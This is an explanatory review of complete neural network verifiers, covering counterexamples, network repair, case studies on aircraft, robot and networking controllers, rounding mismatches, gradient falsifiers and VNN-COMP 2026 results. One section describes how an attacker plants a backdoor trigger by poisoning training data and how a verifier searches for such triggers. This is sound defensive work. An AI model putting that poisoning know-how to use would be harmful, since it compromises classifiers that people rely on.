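# Counterexamples from complete verifiers as tools for debugging and repairing neural networks

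## What does a complete verifier return, and what is a repair?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this when the set is infinite, as it usually is, because a test tries only finitely many inputs. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that the network meets the requirement on the whole set or returns a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the network breaks the requirement. Neural network repair starts from a known fault like this and tries to change the network so that the fault disappears and the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

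Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that could check networks with 300 units. Verifier developers have competed every year since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools in the latest round.

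### ReLU networks, specifications and linear regions

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant (the bias), and outputs max(0, z). This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is on when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and off when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. When z is exactly zero, either label works.

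An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Within a region, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. The function computed by the whole network is therefore made of flat pieces joined at their edges.

A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that the network is allowed to produce on those inputs. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls X the precondition and Y the postcondition, terms from program verification. A network N satisfies the specification if N(x) is in Y for every x in X, and a counterexample is any x in X for which N(x) is outside Y.

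*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses a score s(y) to compare how severe counterexamples are. The score is zero or more when the output y lies in Y and negative when it does not. Verification then means finding the lowest score that any input in X can produce. If that score is zero or more, the specification holds; otherwise, the input that produces it is the most-violating counterexample. An optimal verifier always finds that input, while an early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it reaches, however mild.

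A network small enough to check by hand makes all this concrete. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use one with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

f = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) + ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

The specification requires f to lie in [0, 2] everywhere on the unit square. Two units allow four activation patterns, and all four occur.

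| First unit | Second unit | f in that region | Largest value of f there |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3·x1 + x2 − 1 | 3, at (1, 1) |
| on | off | x1 + 2·x2 − 1 | 1.5, at (0.5, 1) |
| off | on | 2·x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, 0) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The output exceeds the limit only in the region where both units are on, which Fu and Li call A. The point (0.9, 0.9) lies in A and gives 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, so it is a counterexample, with a score of −0.6 under s(y) = min(y, 2 − y). The corner (1, 1) gives 3 and scores −1, the lowest score in the square. An early-exit verifier might return any counterexample, while an optimal one has to return the corner because it has the lowest score.

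The violating inputs all lie in region A, where the output exceeds 2 whenever 3·x1 + x2 is greater than 3. They form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1), which covers one sixth of the square. (Points on the slanted edge give exactly 2, which the specification allows.) Region A covers 55% of the square, so about 30% of A is faulty. This matters for repair because a faulty linear region can still contain mostly correct inputs.

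### Two standard test cases

The most common specification for an image classifier is local robustness. Given an image that the network labels correctly and a small number δ, it requires the network to give the same label to every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most δ. X is then a tiny box around the original image, and Y is the set of outputs in which the original label has the highest score. A counterexample is an image that looks almost the same but gets a different label, commonly called an adversarial example. The box has many dimensions, since even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and one of the competition's benchmarks lets each of them change by up to 1/255 of its range.

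Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen test images. Singh and colleagues contrast it with global properties, which do not depend on any test input and give stronger guarantees. Global properties are hard to write for images because a single pixel has no clear meaning. They are much easier to write for a network whose inputs are speeds and distances, which is a large part of why researchers have favoured one family of small aircraft networks for almost a decade.

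That family comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Katz and colleagues report that an array of 45 neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. The full system has seven inputs. Two of them are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values, and the previous advice, which takes five. Each combination of these two has its own network, which leaves five inputs per network: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

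Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, which is tiny by machine learning standards.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. The third, a typical one, covers head-on encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and pointing almost straight back. The two aircraft are flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second, so they would meet in under a second. On every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The first specification covers a slow intruder more than about 55,900 feet away and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay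 at or below 1,500. Engineers had already run an earlier form of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a bad output between the tested points of a continuous function.

### How a verifier reaches a proof, a counterexample or a timeout

One family of verifiers, the solvers, treats the question as a system of constraints. The input must lie in X, each layer must follow from the one before, and the output must lie outside Y. If some assignment of values meets all the constraints, it contains a counterexample, and the tool reports "sat", for satisfiable. If none does, the specification holds and the tool reports "unsat". Everything in the system is linear except the ReLUs. A crude way to handle them is to try every combination of units on and off, since each combination leaves a linear problem that standard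 methods solve quickly. The toy network has four combinations, but n units can have 2^n, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, delays choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output values disagree, corrects these mismatches one by one, and splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. The researchers often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the remaining units were already fixed as active or inactive.

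Most leading tools now use branch-and-bound, which works with estimates. The verifier first computes the range that each unit's total z can take over X. If the range lies on one side of zero, the unit never switches. If it straddles zero, the unit is unstable, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with the looser region between two straight lines. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The result is an outer estimate, which contains every output the network can produce on X. If the estimate lies inside Y, the property is proved. If it extends outside Y, the network may have a real fault, or the result may be a false alarm caused only by the looseness, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*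 (2025) explains.

The verifier then splits the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to do this: divide the input set into smaller pieces, or take one unstable unit and handle its on and off cases separately. The estimates are tighter on each piece. The search ends with a proof once every piece is proved, or with a counterexample as soon as any piece yields a real one.

On the toy network, both units have totals between −1 and 2, so both are unstable. The upper line for each is (2/3)·(z + 1). Adding the two gives an estimate of (2/3)·(3·x1 + x2 + 1), which is largest at (1, 1), where it is about 3.33 and exceeds the limit of 2. The verifier then runs the real network at (1, 1) and gets 3, which is also over the limit, so it has found a counterexample without any splitting.

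If the limit were 3.1 instead, the network would be safe, since its true maximum is 3. The estimate of 3.33 would still exceed the limit, though, and (1, 1) would be a false alarm. Splitting on whether the second unit is off or on resolves this. With the unit off, f equals the first unit, which never exceeds 2. With it on, the estimate treats its ReLU exactly and becomes (8·x1 + x2)/3, which is at most 3. Both bounds are below 3.1, which proves that the network is safe.

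Real networks can need thousands of splits or far more, and every practical run has a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses limits of 60 and 300 seconds and notes that a time limit makes a theoretically complete method incomplete in practice. Reluplex needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove the first ACAS Xu specification on 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. The 2026 competition still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and a time limit of 116 seconds. Four of the specifications are checked on all 45 networks, and six are checked on one network each.

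Complete verifiers still time out fairly often on larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report a trial on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 of 60,000 questions went unanswered, including about one in seven for one of the networks. A timeout does not show whether the network is safe.

In the competition, a correct proof and a correct counterexample each earn ten points, and a wrong result carries a penalty of 150. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas confirming a proof means trusting the verifier or redoing much of its work. So when two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because it can supply the input.

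Rounding can affect even that check. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so an input whose output is almost exactly on the limit may count as a violation in one program and not in another. Earlier rounds of the competition allowed small errors in both the input and the output, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to lie in X exactly. A counterexample whose output misses being a violation by less than 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers do not use it to overrule another tool's proof.

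No verifier is expected to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have gone without one for decades. Katz and colleagues showed this with 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause of the form "a or b or c" is true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and an extra pair of ReLUs keeps each input close to 0 or 1. For each clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether this sum can reach the number of clauses would solve 3-SAT quickly.

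In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in the original proof and showed that one hidden layer and one output are already enough for NP-hardness. They also found that fixing which units are on leaves only a linear problem, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), small and sparse weights do not make the problem easier.

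Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hard cases don't depend on exact weight values. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier can be guaranteed to be fast on every network, even after small random noise is added to each weight. All of these are worst-case results, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Only experiments can show how often a verifier finishes in time on the networks people actually build.

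### The repair problem

Suppose the verifier has returned a counterexample and someone wants to fix the network. Write θ for all its weights and biases together, and N(x; θ) for its output on x. Boetius and colleagues state the repair problem like this:

minimise J(θ), subject to s(N(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here s is the score from before, and J measures the harm the change does to the network. Without J, a network could meet the condition trivially. One that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies the toy specification, and a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. J can be the loss on the original training data, or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Fu and Li prefer the largest change in the output anywhere in the input domain, because a small change in weights can still produce a large change in behaviour. They also allow the repaired network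 to have a different structure from the original, so a repair may add units as well as adjust weights.

The condition imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each x in X. Checking whether a proposed θ meets them all is itself a verification problem, with the difficulty described above. Counterexample-guided repair is a popular way around this. It finds a counterexample, changes the network to remove it, and repeats until a complete verifier finds none. A provable repair is any change that comes with a guarantee that the stated specification now holds.

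How much such a guarantee covers depends on the specification. Point repair fixes the network on a finite list of inputs, each with the output or range of outputs it should have. Region repair fixes it on every input in a continuous region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a classifier of handwritten digits that is right 96.5% of the time on clean images and 20% of the time on images with added fog. A point repair would correct the classifier on a finite list of foggy images. A region repair could guarantee the right label everywhere on the straight line from a clean image to its foggy version, and so for every intermediate amount of fog.

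Neither kind of guarantee covers inputs outside the specification, so researchers measure what happens there. Drawdown is the accuracy that a repaired network loses on inputs that were not the target of the repair, usually the original test set. Generalisation is the accuracy it gains on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not part of the repair, such as other foggy digits. Both are measured on samples, so even a repair that generalises very well may leave a counterexample close to an input it fixed. Only a region repair rules that out, and only within its own region.

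A point repair can fix every input on its list and still be useless, because its guarantee doesn't cover nearby inputs or outputs that were already correct. In the toy network, subtracting 0.6 from every output repairs the point (0.9, 0.9) by lowering its output from 2.6 to exactly 2. But the corner (1, 1) now gives 2.4, so it remains a counterexample, along with a small triangle around it that covers about 2.7% of the square. The output at (0, 0) also drops from 0 to −0.6, below the lower limit. The same happens wherever the output used to be under 0.6, which is 26.6% of the square. The repair increases the share of inputs that break the specification from a sixth to more than a quarter.

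## What faults have complete verifiers found, and were they real?

### Aircraft networks

In 2017 Reluplex found a counterexample in N2,9, one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. This network is used when the last advice was "weak left" and the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. Katz and colleagues specified that, with that much time left, either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" should have the lowest score if the intruder is behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in almost the same direction, and both aircraft are flying at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. After about 11 hours and almost 117,000 splits, Reluplex returned an input on which some other advice scored lowest. The original lookup table gives different advice from the network on that input.

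The fault was real, but simulations had already found the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. ACAS Xu networks have since served as test cases for repair, for example in Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*.

Another of the ten specifications produced far more counterexamples but led to no repairs. It covers a slow, distant intruder and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest (worst) score. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues then decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network whose last advice was a turn may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The 35 counterexamples were correct, but the specification was stricter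 than the designers needed.

### Choosing a robot controller from 780 candidates

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, adjusting its weights to favour actions that earn more reward. The trained network is called a policy. Developers usually have no list of correct answers to test a policy against, so they tend to judge it by how often it succeeds.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. Each policy reads seven laser distance sensors and the target's direction and distance, then moves the robot forward or turns it left or right. The networks have just two hidden layers of 16 units each. Every policy reached its target in at least 96% of training runs, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one to another.

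The researchers then checked six specifications on each policy with Marabou, a complete verifier from the same line of work as Reluplex. Three concern collisions and require that the policy not choose forward when an obstacle is just ahead, or ahead and slightly to one side, and another direction is clear. The other three concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever.

Loops are harder to check because they involve several decisions in a row. The robot turns by exactly 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring sensors, so after a right turn six of the seven readings are old ones shifted by one place. This lets the verifier link one decision to the next without a map. Checking for a left-right-left-right loop takes two linked copies of the network, and checking for a full rotation takes twelve.

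| Training algorithm | Policies that can collide | Policies that can get stuck alternating left and right |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 |

Of the 780 policies, 778 broke at least one specification. The other two were both trained with PPO. One was much more cautious and would move forward only if the obstacle ahead was twice as far away as the other policy required. About 10% of the queries timed out, all of them about full rotations.

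Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops on a physical robot, so these faults were not artefacts of the mathematics. In one simulated example, the robot turns right and left forever even though its path to the target is clear. Adding an obstacle to its left changes the sensor readings enough to break the loop and let the robot reach the target. Gradient attacks on the same policies missed about a third of the collision faults.

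The verifier was less useful for ranking the policies. Almost every policy failed the check, and a policy that goes wrong on a tiny set of inputs fails it just as one that often drives into walls does. The results did differ between training algorithms. Amir and colleagues saved each policy at five stages of training and looked for cases where a policy satisfied a rotation specification and then broke it after more training. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO.

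### Internet traffic, video and job scheduling

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL and applied it to three published controllers. whiRL chains k copies of the network together and adds constraints on how the surroundings can respond to each decision. The counterexample is then a sequence of up to k situations instead of a single input.

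Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet, using recent measurements of delay and packet loss. When conditions are excellent, it should eventually speed up. whiRL found a repeating pair of states in which Aurora keeps slowing down until it reaches the minimum rate and stays there. Aurora should also slow down when at least half of its packets are lost, but whiRL found an input with heavy loss on which Aurora doesn't change its rate.

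Pensieve picks the resolution of each four-second chunk of a video. For every video length tested, from 12 to 36 seconds, whiRL found a case where chunks download faster than they play and Pensieve still chooses the lowest resolution throughout. The researchers suspect that training penalized interruptions so heavily that the policy became too cautious. DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster, violated three of its four specifications. In two of these violations, it tried to start a job when all the processors and memory were in use.

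Eliyahu and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these results. Marabou could not handle Aurora's original activation function, so they replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. Pensieve and DeepRM normally sample their actions from a probability distribution, but the researchers checked deterministic versions. Some of these systems also have handwritten rules that override the network's bad decisions. The counterexamples are therefore faults in close variants of the published systems, and showing them in the originals would require further testing.

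Checking k steps cannot rule out a fault at step k + 1. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with whiRL 2.0, which uses k-induction. This technique searches for a faulty run of k steps from any state, including states the system might never reach. If it finds none, and shorter runs have no faults either, the specification holds for runs of every length. If it finds one that starts from an unreachable state, that run does not show a real fault, and the search has to continue with a larger k.

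Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) take a more recent approach in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. They require that a small change to any input not cause a large change in the network's decision. The verifier receives two copies of the network and searches for two nearby inputs that break this rule.

Zangooei and colleagues looked for counterexamples in CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In one, the network has few devices, little traffic and no recent service failures, and CMARS allocates 3 of its 30 units. Changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the allocation to 29. The researchers warn that measurement noise or an attacker could cause such jumps. They suggest retraining on these counterexamples but did not do it.

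They also checked Pensieve at several stages of training. Some specifications that held at one stage failed later, much as in the robot experiments. A proof therefore applies only to one set of weights, and the developer has to check again after any further training.

### Hidden triggers in poisoned classifiers

An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changing their labels to a target label. The trained network works normally on clean images but gives the target label whenever the trigger is present. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues used a complete verifier to search for a trigger.

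A trigger differs from an ordinary adversarial example because the same patch must work on many images. Sun and colleagues handle this in steps:

1. Pick a test image, a small square position on it and a possible target label.
2. Fix all the pixels outside the square and ask the verifier for values inside it that produce the target label.
3. If such values exist, paste the same patch onto the other test images and count how many also get the target label.
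4. If enough do, report a trigger. Otherwise, rule out those exact values and ask again.

If too many images have no working patch of that size, the method reports that the network is free of poisoning. As written, though, it treats a search that timed out like one that proved no patch exists, so the verdict is a proof only if no search timed out.

The researchers trained digit classifiers on poisoned data so that a white square in the bottom right corner made them label every image a "7". They used Marabou to search two small networks for 3-by-3-pixel patches that produced this label. The patches it found worked on 86% to 97% of images. They also worked on two larger convolutional networks trained on the same poisoned data, with success rates of 40% to 81%. The larger of these has about 746,000 parameters and did not have to be verified directly.

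A second experiment used traffic sign classifiers trained so that a Firefox logo triggers "turn right". The complete verifier nnenum took about 85 minutes to find a patch for the smaller network. The patch worked on just over 30% of test images for that network and on 60% for the larger one.

The patches often differed from the planted trigger in both position and pixel values, so the verifier found a working trigger but not necessarily the attacker's. The search was also lenient, stopping as soon as a patch worked on a single image. The verifier's guarantee covers only that image, and Sun and colleagues measured the patch's success on other images afterwards.

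The same method also found patches for networks trained on clean data, making one network classify 57% of images as "2" and another 68%. So finding a trigger does not prove that someone poisoned the data. However, only the patches from poisoned networks transferred to the convolutional networks. Transfer might be a better sign of poisoning than the patch itself, although the experiments are too small to settle this.

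### What one counterexample leaves out

A counterexample usually has other faulty inputs around it, because a ReLU network is continuous and an output clearly outside the allowed set stays outside when the input changes very slightly. The counterexample does not show how large this patch of faulty inputs is, whether there are others elsewhere, how often the system will receive such inputs in use, or which weights are responsible.

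The distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is also useful to know. Katz and colleagues estimated it by repeating the robustness check with different values of δ, the largest change allowed to any input value. Around one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none at δ = 0.025, so the nearest adversarial example lies between those distances. More checks would narrow the range.

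This distance can be used to test defences. When an attack fails against a supposedly robust network, either the defence works or the attack is weak. A complete verifier can measure the smallest successful change before and after the defence, on the same inputs. If that distance grows, the defence helped on those inputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample much closer than the attack did, the attack made the defence look stronger than it was. Long running times limit this approach. For another ACAS Xu input, Reluplex needed about four hours to prove robustness at δ = 0.1, on a network with only 300 units.

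The distance to the nearest fault doesn't give the size of the faulty set. One way to find the whole set is to compute exact reachable sets, which contain all the outputs each linear region can produce. In the toy network, only region A produces outputs above the limit of 2, and solving backwards from those outputs gives the whole triangle of violating inputs. This method is exact, but a large network can have far too many regions to work through.

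Another way is to divide the inputs into cells and run the verifier on each. It can prove that a cell is entirely safe or, by checking the opposite specification, that it is entirely faulty. The remaining cells are mixed and can be split again. On the toy network with 16 equal cells, 11 are safe, one is faulty (apart from a single corner point) and four are mixed, so the faulty share of the square is between 6% and 31%. Splitting each mixed cell into four narrows this to between 11% and 23%. The true share is one sixth, or about 17%.

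Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, defines the problems of counting the inputs that break a specification and finding all the regions where they lie. Counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because a count of zero proves that the specification holds. Marzari therefore offers an approximate counting method alongside an exact one, and methods that list the regions with a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one.

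Exact answers take far more computation when inputs have many dimensions. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into eight pieces gives 32,768 cells, which is manageable if most are easy to check. But a small colour image has 3,072 values, and cutting each in half gives a number of cells with 925 digits. Random sampling avoids this problem and gives a good estimate of the share of inputs that trigger a fault when that share is large, but it will probably miss a fault that affects one input in a billion.

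Knowing the share of sensor readings on which each robot policy fails would have been much more useful than knowing only that 778 policies have some fault, because one policy might fail on 0.001% of readings and another on 10%.

### When the deployed program disagrees with the verifier

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers round. Consider a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1, one hidden unit and one output:

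h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000)

f = h − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, f always equals x. Many networks run in single precision, a 32-bit format that can only represent multiples of 8 near 100 million. The computer therefore rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, and f is 0 for every x.

Rounding can make a verifier's proofs, as well as its counterexamples, wrong for the running program. If the specification requires f to be at least 0.5, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic will correctly prove that f meets it, but the running program violates it on every input. If the specification instead requires f to be at most 0.4, every input is a counterexample in exact arithmetic, but the running program never violates it.

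The result also depends on the order of operations. The ReLU has no effect in this example because its input is always positive, so a program that dropped it and subtracted the two large numbers first would get the right answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues from this that existing verifiers verify the wrong thing. Their guarantees cover an idealised full-precision network, but users run a particular program on particular hardware.

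The weights in this example are unrealistic, and a normally trained network would have much smaller rounding errors. Such errors still matter when an output is borderline, as in the competition, and someone could design a network to exploit them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the usual file formats for networks omit details such as number types and numerical optimisations, so a verifier that reads such a file cannot detect these errors. The study tests whether general software verification tools can check the network's actual code, after earlier attempts gave mixed results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines the mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic for robustness certificates that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

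Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex uses 64-bit numbers, and Katz and colleagues had it check its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuild its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They note that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

A developer can catch a false counterexample by running it through the deployed program on its intended hardware, but no single run can expose a false proof.

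### Inputs that no sensor would produce

A counterexample can pass all these checks and still describe something impossible. Specifications usually let each input vary independently within its own range, but real measurements are often linked. Pensieve, for instance, receives both the download time and the download speed of recent video chunks, and for a chunk of a given size one determines the other. If the specification omits this relation, a verifier can return a counterexample in which a chunk downloaded quickly at a low speed.

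Most verifiers accept only constraints made of linear pieces, so they can't directly encode the link size = speed × time. Eliyahu and colleagues got around this by fixing one of the linked values in each query. Zangooei and colleagues raise the measured speed slightly and leave the download times unchanged, so some of their Pensieve counterexamples may describe pairs of measurements that could not both be accurate. This is less of a problem because the controller's readings always contain small errors.

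The same concern applies to counterexamples that are sequences of steps. If whiRL's constraints allow the environment to respond in ways it never would, a counterexample may contain an impossible step. Proofs remain valid in that case, because they cover every possible sequence as well as some impossible ones.

An impossible input can still reveal a decision boundary in the wrong place, and the same mistake may extend to inputs that do occur. Suppose the toy network only receives inputs with x2 of at most 0.5. The counterexample (0.9, 0.9) is then impossible, but the faulty triangle also contains (1, 0.25), where the output is 2.25. If the network instead only receives inputs with x1 of at most 0.6, the output never exceeds 2 and the fault is harmless.

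So the reply is a guess about a particular network, and the verifier can test it by searching a narrower set of inputs. Zangooei and colleagues did something close to this with a version of Aurora. A solver found violations of all three specifications over the full range of each input, but every verifier they tried proved all three when they kept only the middle 70% of each range.

Aurora has nine inputs in this version, so keeping 70% of each range leaves only about 4% of the possible combinations (0.7⁹). The excluded values may also be plausible. Extreme delay and heavy packet loss lie near the ends of the ranges, and a congestion controller is meant to handle those conditions.

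## Do you need a complete verifier to find a fault?

Reluplex took about 11 hours to find its counterexample in the ACAS Xu network N2,9. The 2026 competition included the same problem, and the winning tool took about half a second or less to find a counterexample to each violated ACAS Xu specification. Exhaustive search may have contributed little to that speed. Falsifiers, which can find counterexamples but never prove that there are none, often succeed in a fraction of a second. If they find nearly all the faults that verifiers find, someone who only wants counterexamples has little reason to run a verifier.

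### How a gradient attack searches

The standard falsifier is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input:

1. Pick a random starting input in X.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This shows, for each input value, whether raising or lowering it would lower the score.
3. Move every value one small step in the direction that lowers the score.
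4. If a value has left its allowed range, set it to the nearest end of the range. This is the projection.
5. Run the network on the new input. If the score is negative, stop and return the counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of steps, the attack gives up and restarts from a new random input.

Suppose the attack tries to push the toy network's output above its limit of 2 by changing each input by 0.1 per step. It starts at (0.5, 0.5), where both units are on and increasing either input raises the output. After three steps it reaches (0.8, 0.8), where the output is 2.2.

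The same attack fails from (0.5, 0.1). The first unit is off there, so f = 2·x1 − x2, and the attack increases x1 and decreases x2. After five steps it reaches (1, 0), where the output is exactly 2, which the specification allows. Raising x2 from there would turn the first unit on and lift the output above 2. But the unit's total is exactly zero at (1, 0), which most software counts as off, and a unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient therefore still points towards a smaller x2, and the attack stays at (1, 0). If both units are off at the start, the gradient is zero and the attack never moves.

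In this network, PGD fails from every starting point at which the first unit is off, which is a quarter of the square. Random restarts solve the problem here, since ten starts would all fail only about once in a million attempts. Larger networks also have local minima of the score, where every small move makes it worse although a counterexample exists further away. If a share p of starting points leads to a counterexample, n restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, 1,000 restarts still miss it 99.9% of the time.

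Some falsifiers don't use gradients. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) gave the score to a general-purpose global optimiser, which needs only the network's outputs. They treated this search as fast but incomplete and used a verifier for the final check.

### Attack first, then search

Many verifiers now contain a falsifier. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs, then computes reachable sets, starting with rough estimates and moving to exact ones. It already worked this way a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) repeatedly runs a gradient attack with different settings, alongside a branch-and-bound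 search that may take up to 30 minutes per question.

Running an attack first saves time because bounds can never prove a false specification. Without an attack, the verifier may keep running on a false specification until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. *Veriphi* (2026) measured the saving on 512 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Calculating bounds alone took an average of 1.21 seconds per image. Running an attack first cut this to 0.22 seconds, including 0.08 for the attack, which found counterexamples for 40% of the images.

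If all images took equally long, skipping 40% of them would have cut the average only to about 0.8 seconds, so the skipped images were probably much slower than the rest. That makes sense if the calculation stops once it has a proof and otherwise uses its whole budget.

### What the 2026 competition found

The main track of the competition has 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. The winner, a branch-and-bound verifier called α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Two other entrants show how many counterexamples a falsifier can find by itself. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a deliberately basic baseline, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property from bounds without splitting, so all its counterexamples come from PGD. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, spreads sample points evenly over X and refines the most promising ones with standard optimisers.

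SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner and more than the complete verifiers NeuralSAT (998), NNV (963) and CORA (898). It found only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. It also ran on a machine without a graphics processor, while the winner had one. These are some of the counts that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
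|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 127 | 126 | no result |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 45 | 0 | no result |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 38 | 35 | no result |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 36 | no result | no result |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 33 | 33 | no result |
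| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | 11 | 11 | no result |
| Power grid predictions | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 1,182 | 1,007 | 355 |

Taking the better of the two falsifiers on each benchmark gives 1,072 counterexamples, or 91% of the winner's total. More than half of all the violations come from the safeNLP benchmark, though, and without it the figure falls to 79%.

That leaves about 110 counterexamples that the falsifiers seem to have missed. Most of them come from three benchmarks:

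- SoundnessBench accounts for 45. Its questions are synthetic, and its designers deliberately hid counterexamples from attacks such as PGD.
- The traffic sign classifiers account for 36. These networks round internal values to +1 or −1, and a rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD gets no direction to follow.
- A stability check for a drone controller accounts for 12. NNV found nine of these and proved none of the benchmark's other questions, which suggests that its simulated inputs were enough to find them.

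The other 17 are spread over seven benchmarks. Some of the 110 may be due to problems with the tools. For example, SuperSimple has no result on one benchmark where seven other tools answered every question, so it probably failed to run there.

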